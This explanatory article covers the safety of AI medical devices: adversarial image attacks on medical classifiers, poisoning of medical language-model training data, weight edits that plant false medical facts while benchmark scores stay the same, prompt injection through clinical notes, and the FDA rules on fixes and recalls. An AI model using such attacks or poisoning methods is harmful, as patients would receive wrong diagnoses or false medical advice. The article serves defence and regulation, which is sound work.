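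A hospital that can't tell which scans are affected has to choose between the first two rows. Let G be the share of cancers that a working model helps radiologists find and that they would otherwise miss. Let L be the extra share that radiologists miss when they follow the flawed model. The hospital should then use this rule:

**Stop using the model if the share of patients affected is greater than G ÷ (G + L)**

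Here G is 8 percentage points (15 − 7) and L is 25 (40 − 15), so the hospital should stop using the model if the flaw affects more than about 24% of patients. If some missed cancers tend to be more serious than others, the hospital has to give them more weight.

G is the most uncertain input. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that hardly any of these devices had been studied to see whether patients did better. A hospital may therefore have no reliable estimate of what it would lose by switching a model off. If G is close to zero, even a rare flaw is reason enough to stop using the model.

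The table also assumes that the hospital can find the extra hours. If it can't, withdrawing the model leaves it 167 hours short, and about 1,670 scans go temporarily unread, of which about 17 would show cancer. Delay can be more dangerous in emergency care. FDA guidance reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics cites a German hospital that had to divert patients during a ransomware attack in 2020.

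### When doctors follow wrong advice

A second reader, a warning and a doctor's final approval all depend on someone noticing that the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists notice such errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

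The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the drop among the experienced readers is too large to ignore. It may have been optimistic to assume that the invented hospital's radiologists would still find 60% of the cancers that the model had marked as healthy.

A hospital can reduce the problem by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the model's, though this uses up some of the time the model was meant to save. A second reader should also work without the model's answer. Two radiologists who each miss 40% of the affected cancers independently will both miss only 16%, but the second reader adds almost nothing if both follow the same wrong answer from the model.

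Warnings can also fail because staff don't always use devices as the maker intended. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched 903 devices to reports of problems. The most common category among recalled devices was how people used them, reported for 12 of 43. If a maker sends a letter telling staff not to rely on a result for patients under 18, they may not follow that instruction either. Blocking the result for those patients in software would be more reliable, if the maker can do it quickly.

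### Attacks on medical images

The example above concerns a flaw that shows up by accident. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, gave an early warning about deliberate attacks. They built three image classifiers similar to the best published ones. One looked for eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in photographs of the skin. They then attacked each classifier in several ways, with these results:

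| Images | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has only a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, attacker has only a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image, for comparison | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

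Each classifier chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means the attacker could get almost any answer they wanted. Simply covering part of the image did much less damage, as the last row shows.

The classifiers were also extremely confident in their wrong answers. On retinal photographs, their average confidence rose from 90.4% on unaltered images to 100% on images that an attacker with a copy of the model had invisibly altered. Changing the confidence threshold for acting on an answer would therefore not stop this attack.

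Finlayson and colleagues thought money was the most likely motive for an attack. An insurer might refuse to pay for skin surgery unless a model confirms the diagnosis, so a dishonest dermatologist could alter the photographs to get the surgery approved. They mention a real dermatologist in Florida who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, though that case didn't involve AI. An insurer could also alter images so that fewer patients qualify for an expensive operation. Requiring a doctor to approve the model's answer would be useless against the dishonest dermatologist, because the doctor is the attacker.

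An outside expert might not notice the attack either, because specialists often disagree about borderline images, and an attacker who alters only those can pass off the wrong answer as a matter of opinion. Finlayson and colleagues suggest having the camera or scanner store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that anyone can check later whether the image has changed. Another option is to have a third party process the images, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can alter them on the way. A hospital could adopt either measure without waiting for a fixed model. Neither stops an attacker who sticks a patch on the camera lens, because the image is already altered when the camera takes it.

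The team followed this work with a policy article in *Science* in 2019. It argued that competing financial interests make medicine a likely place for such attacks to appear first, according to Harvard Law School's summary. It also proposed that regulators assess a device's resistance to attack before approving it, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, noted at the time that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

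### Poisoned medical language models

Language models that answer medical questions have a different weakness, since they learn from more text than anyone can check. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a *Nature Medicine* study by planting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. The false text made up 0.001% of the training data, or one word in every 100,000.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the poisoned models produced 4.8% more harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, and describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. The increase is modest, but the models' scores on standard tests did not change, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

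Standard tests can miss this kind of poisoning because they cover so many subjects. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, and five of them concern the vaccine the attacker lied about. Even if the poisoned model gets all five wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for random variation. The questions are also often multiple choice, and a model may pick the right option from a list but still repeat the false claim when a patient asks an open question.

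An attacker can get the same result by changing the weights of a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the false facts but did as well as before on other medical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model from an unknown source therefore can't rely on a good exam score to show that nobody has tampered with it.

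In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend adding tests that make the model reason through a complicated case, because faulty knowledge is more likely to surface there. That sounds plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. If the case doesn't involve the poisoned subject, the test would probably miss the problem too.

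### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tested a stopgap that leaves the poisoned weights in place. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check has three steps:

1. Extract the medical claims from the model's answer.
2. Look for each claim in the graph.
3. Flag the answer if the graph does not support a claim.

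The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content (recall), and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful (precision). Since it needs no retraining, a hospital or developer could prepare it in advance and use it on any language model. (The review also gives a combined score, called F1, of 85.7%. The two figures above would give 86.3%, so the researchers may have averaged the scores in some other way.)

The precision would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because most of a working medical assistant's answers are harmless. Suppose half of the test material was harmful. The two figures then imply that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless material. Now apply the same rates to 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful:

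| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 92 | 8 |
| Harmless answers | 2,093 | 7,807 |

Only about 4% of the flagged answers would be harmful. Staff couldn't review 2,185 answers by hand, but the software could add a reference to each one or replace it with approved text. The graph has to be up to date, because the check will flag a correct statement about a new drug that isn't in the graph yet. The check also can't detect harmful omissions, such as an answer that leaves out a dangerous side effect.

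For assistants that read documents or carry out tasks, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection, for instance through a clinical note, is often more pressing than poisoning. Goh and colleagues recommend limiting what such an assistant may do. For example, it could draft discharge instructions and medication changes but not update the record until a clinician approves them. The clinician may still approve a wrong dose, for the same reason that radiologists accept wrong ratings, so the hospital should also block doses outside a safe range.

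Goh and colleagues list who should be responsible for each safeguard. The hospital's IT security staff keep the logs and control access, the committee that oversees clinical quality decides what the model may be used for, and clinicians approve important actions. Without an agreed list like this, a hospital may spend the first day of an emergency working out who has the authority to switch the model off.

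### Thirty days to warn, sixty to fix

The maker also has to consider the regulator. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) divides security flaws by the risk to patients that remains after existing protections. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the maker can usually fix the flaw as a routine update without reporting it. If it is unacceptable, the maker normally has to report the correction to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce this rule when the maker meets four conditions:

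1. Nobody knows of a death or serious injury linked to the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the maker tells customers about it, identifies temporary protections and plans a repair.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, the maker tests a fix and distributes it.
4. The maker belongs to an organisation that shares information about such flaws, and passes on what it tells customers.

A maker that needs 90 days to repair a flaw loses the exemption and has to report the flaw, but the 30 and 60 days are not legal deadlines for repair. The FDA can still take action against a device that remains dangerous.

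In one of the FDA's examples, a maker has no software fix ready, so it tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks. This makes the risk acceptable until the maker distributes a patch within 60 days. Disconnection works when the attacker has to reach the device over the network, but it would not help against an altered image that hospital staff load themselves.

Sixty days is very little time to retrain a diagnostic model. In the earlier example of counter-data, two radiologists had to label each of 10,000 scans, which took 3,333 hours. Finishing that in 60 days would take nearly ten radiologists working full time and leave no time for training or testing. However, the FDA accepts that a protection added around the device can sometimes be the long-term solution. A maker could therefore meet the 60-day condition by adding a filter or restricting the model to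 certain scanners, if that makes the risk acceptable.

The guidance also recommends that a temporary protection not create more risk to the device's safety and essential functions than the flaw does. At the invented hospital, for example, withdrawing the model from every scanner would have caused more missed cancers than leaving it on, while withdrawing it from one type of scanner would have prevented five missed cancers.

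This guidance was written for security flaws in general, and its examples involve malware, passwords and open network ports. It applies reasonably well to attacks that use altered images. A model that misreads scans from a new machine, with no attacker involved, has an ordinary defect. The maker generally has 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health.

### Section 524B

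In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the law on medical devices, and it took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The company must also list the device's software components, including any open-source ones, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

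The law requires device makers to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular and reasonably justified schedule, and to fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that schedule. It does not set a number of days for either. It applies only to devices submitted for review after it took effect, so it does not cover many older devices still in hospitals.

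The FDA has kept revising its compliance advice, most recently on 3 February 2026 (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, the agency recommends security measures without requiring particular ones. A list of components helps a device maker find every product that contains a flawed piece of open-source code. It would be just as useful for finding products that use a flawed open-weight model, but only if the maker records which model and version each product was built from.

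Hospitals also have to install the fix. Finlayson and colleagues expected flaws in medical software to persist for years because hospitals run large, tightly connected systems that are expensive to change. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still classified diseases with codes published in 1978, although newer ones had been available since 1990. Changing the codes was a far bigger job than replacing one model because it affected billing and records throughout the hospital. But a new model may still have to work with those old systems, and the hospital will want to test it first.

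### Model changes approved in advance

Makers can usually install a routine security patch without another FDA review, but new weights may need one because they could change any diagnosis the model makes. A significant change to the design requires a new submission, usually through 510(k), the FDA's procedure for devices that resemble one already on sale. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time a maker takes to answer questions. A maker that needs this review is therefore unlikely to deliver retrained weights within 60 days.

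A device maker can avoid the delay of another FDA submission if a predetermined change control plan already covers the change. The maker includes the plan in its original application, and the FDA approves it along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely effects. The FDA published a version of the guidance in December 2024 and the latest one on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

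Whether a plan covers an emergency repair depends on what the maker thought to include. These are the likely answers for some common repairs:

| Emergency change | Would the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more scans of a kind the plan lists | Yes, if the new model passes the planned tests |
| Moving the alarm threshold | Yes, within any range the plan allows |
| Retraining on images altered by an attacker | Only if the plan includes such images and a test of resistance to them |
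| Adding a filter that rejects suspicious images | Only if the plan describes the filter |
| Switching to a different kind of network | Probably not |
| Releasing a model that fixes the flaw but fails another planned test | No |

The third row matters most for a zero-day, because a maker can describe a type of repair in advance even when the attack is unknown. For example, its plan could allow retraining on altered images as long as the new model's accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary scans stays within one percentage point of the old model's, with a separate limit on how much worse it can perform for each group of patients. The plan would then cover many attacks that were unknown when the FDA approved it. The FDA is unlikely to approve a broader plan to "fix any future flaw", because the maker could not assess its effects.

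The last row could cause the most difficulty. Training a model to resist attacks often makes it slightly less accurate on ordinary images, so a successful repair might miss an accuracy target set before anyone knew of the flaw. The maker would then have to improve the repair, ask for a new review, or keep the stopgap in place for longer. A plan removes only the wait for the regulator, so labelling and testing still take as long as they would without one.

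European rules put more emphasis on reporting. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to tell users about corrective action through field safety notices, which national authorities publish. As adopted in 2017, the regulation gives a maker up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Unlike the FDA's guidance, it sets no 60-day target for a security fix. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plans. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. It is less clear how this would apply to a model that does not change until the maker retrains it in an emergency.

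### Recalls of AI devices

Recall records give some idea of how often AI devices turn out to be faulty and how soon. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. Some had been recalled several times, so the total was 182 recall events:

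| Cause given by the maker | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

(The remaining two events presumably fall under the study's fifth category, changes made after the device went on sale.)

Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through 510(k). Ren and colleagues used one recall date per device and found a median of 458 days from approval to recall. If the flaws were there from the start, half of the recalled devices had been on sale with them for at least 15 months. Later updates may have introduced some of the flaws, and patients would have been exposed to those for less time.

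At the end of the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the recalls (59.3%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall can stay open after the fix is written, while the maker tracks down the last few devices or completes the paperwork, so these figures don't show how long the fixes took to write. The study also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it probably misses many of the quickest repairs.

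Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, but testing on patients would probably have caught some of the 109 diagnostic and measurement faults. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push those companies to launch too soon. Larger companies may also sell more units and monitor them better, which would reveal more faults.

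Neither study identifies a recall that followed an attack on a model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because both studies sorted recalls by what went wrong with the device and had no category for deliberate attacks. If a dermatologist altered photographs to justify unnecessary surgery and the maker eventually recalled the model, the recall would probably be counted as an ordinary diagnostic error.
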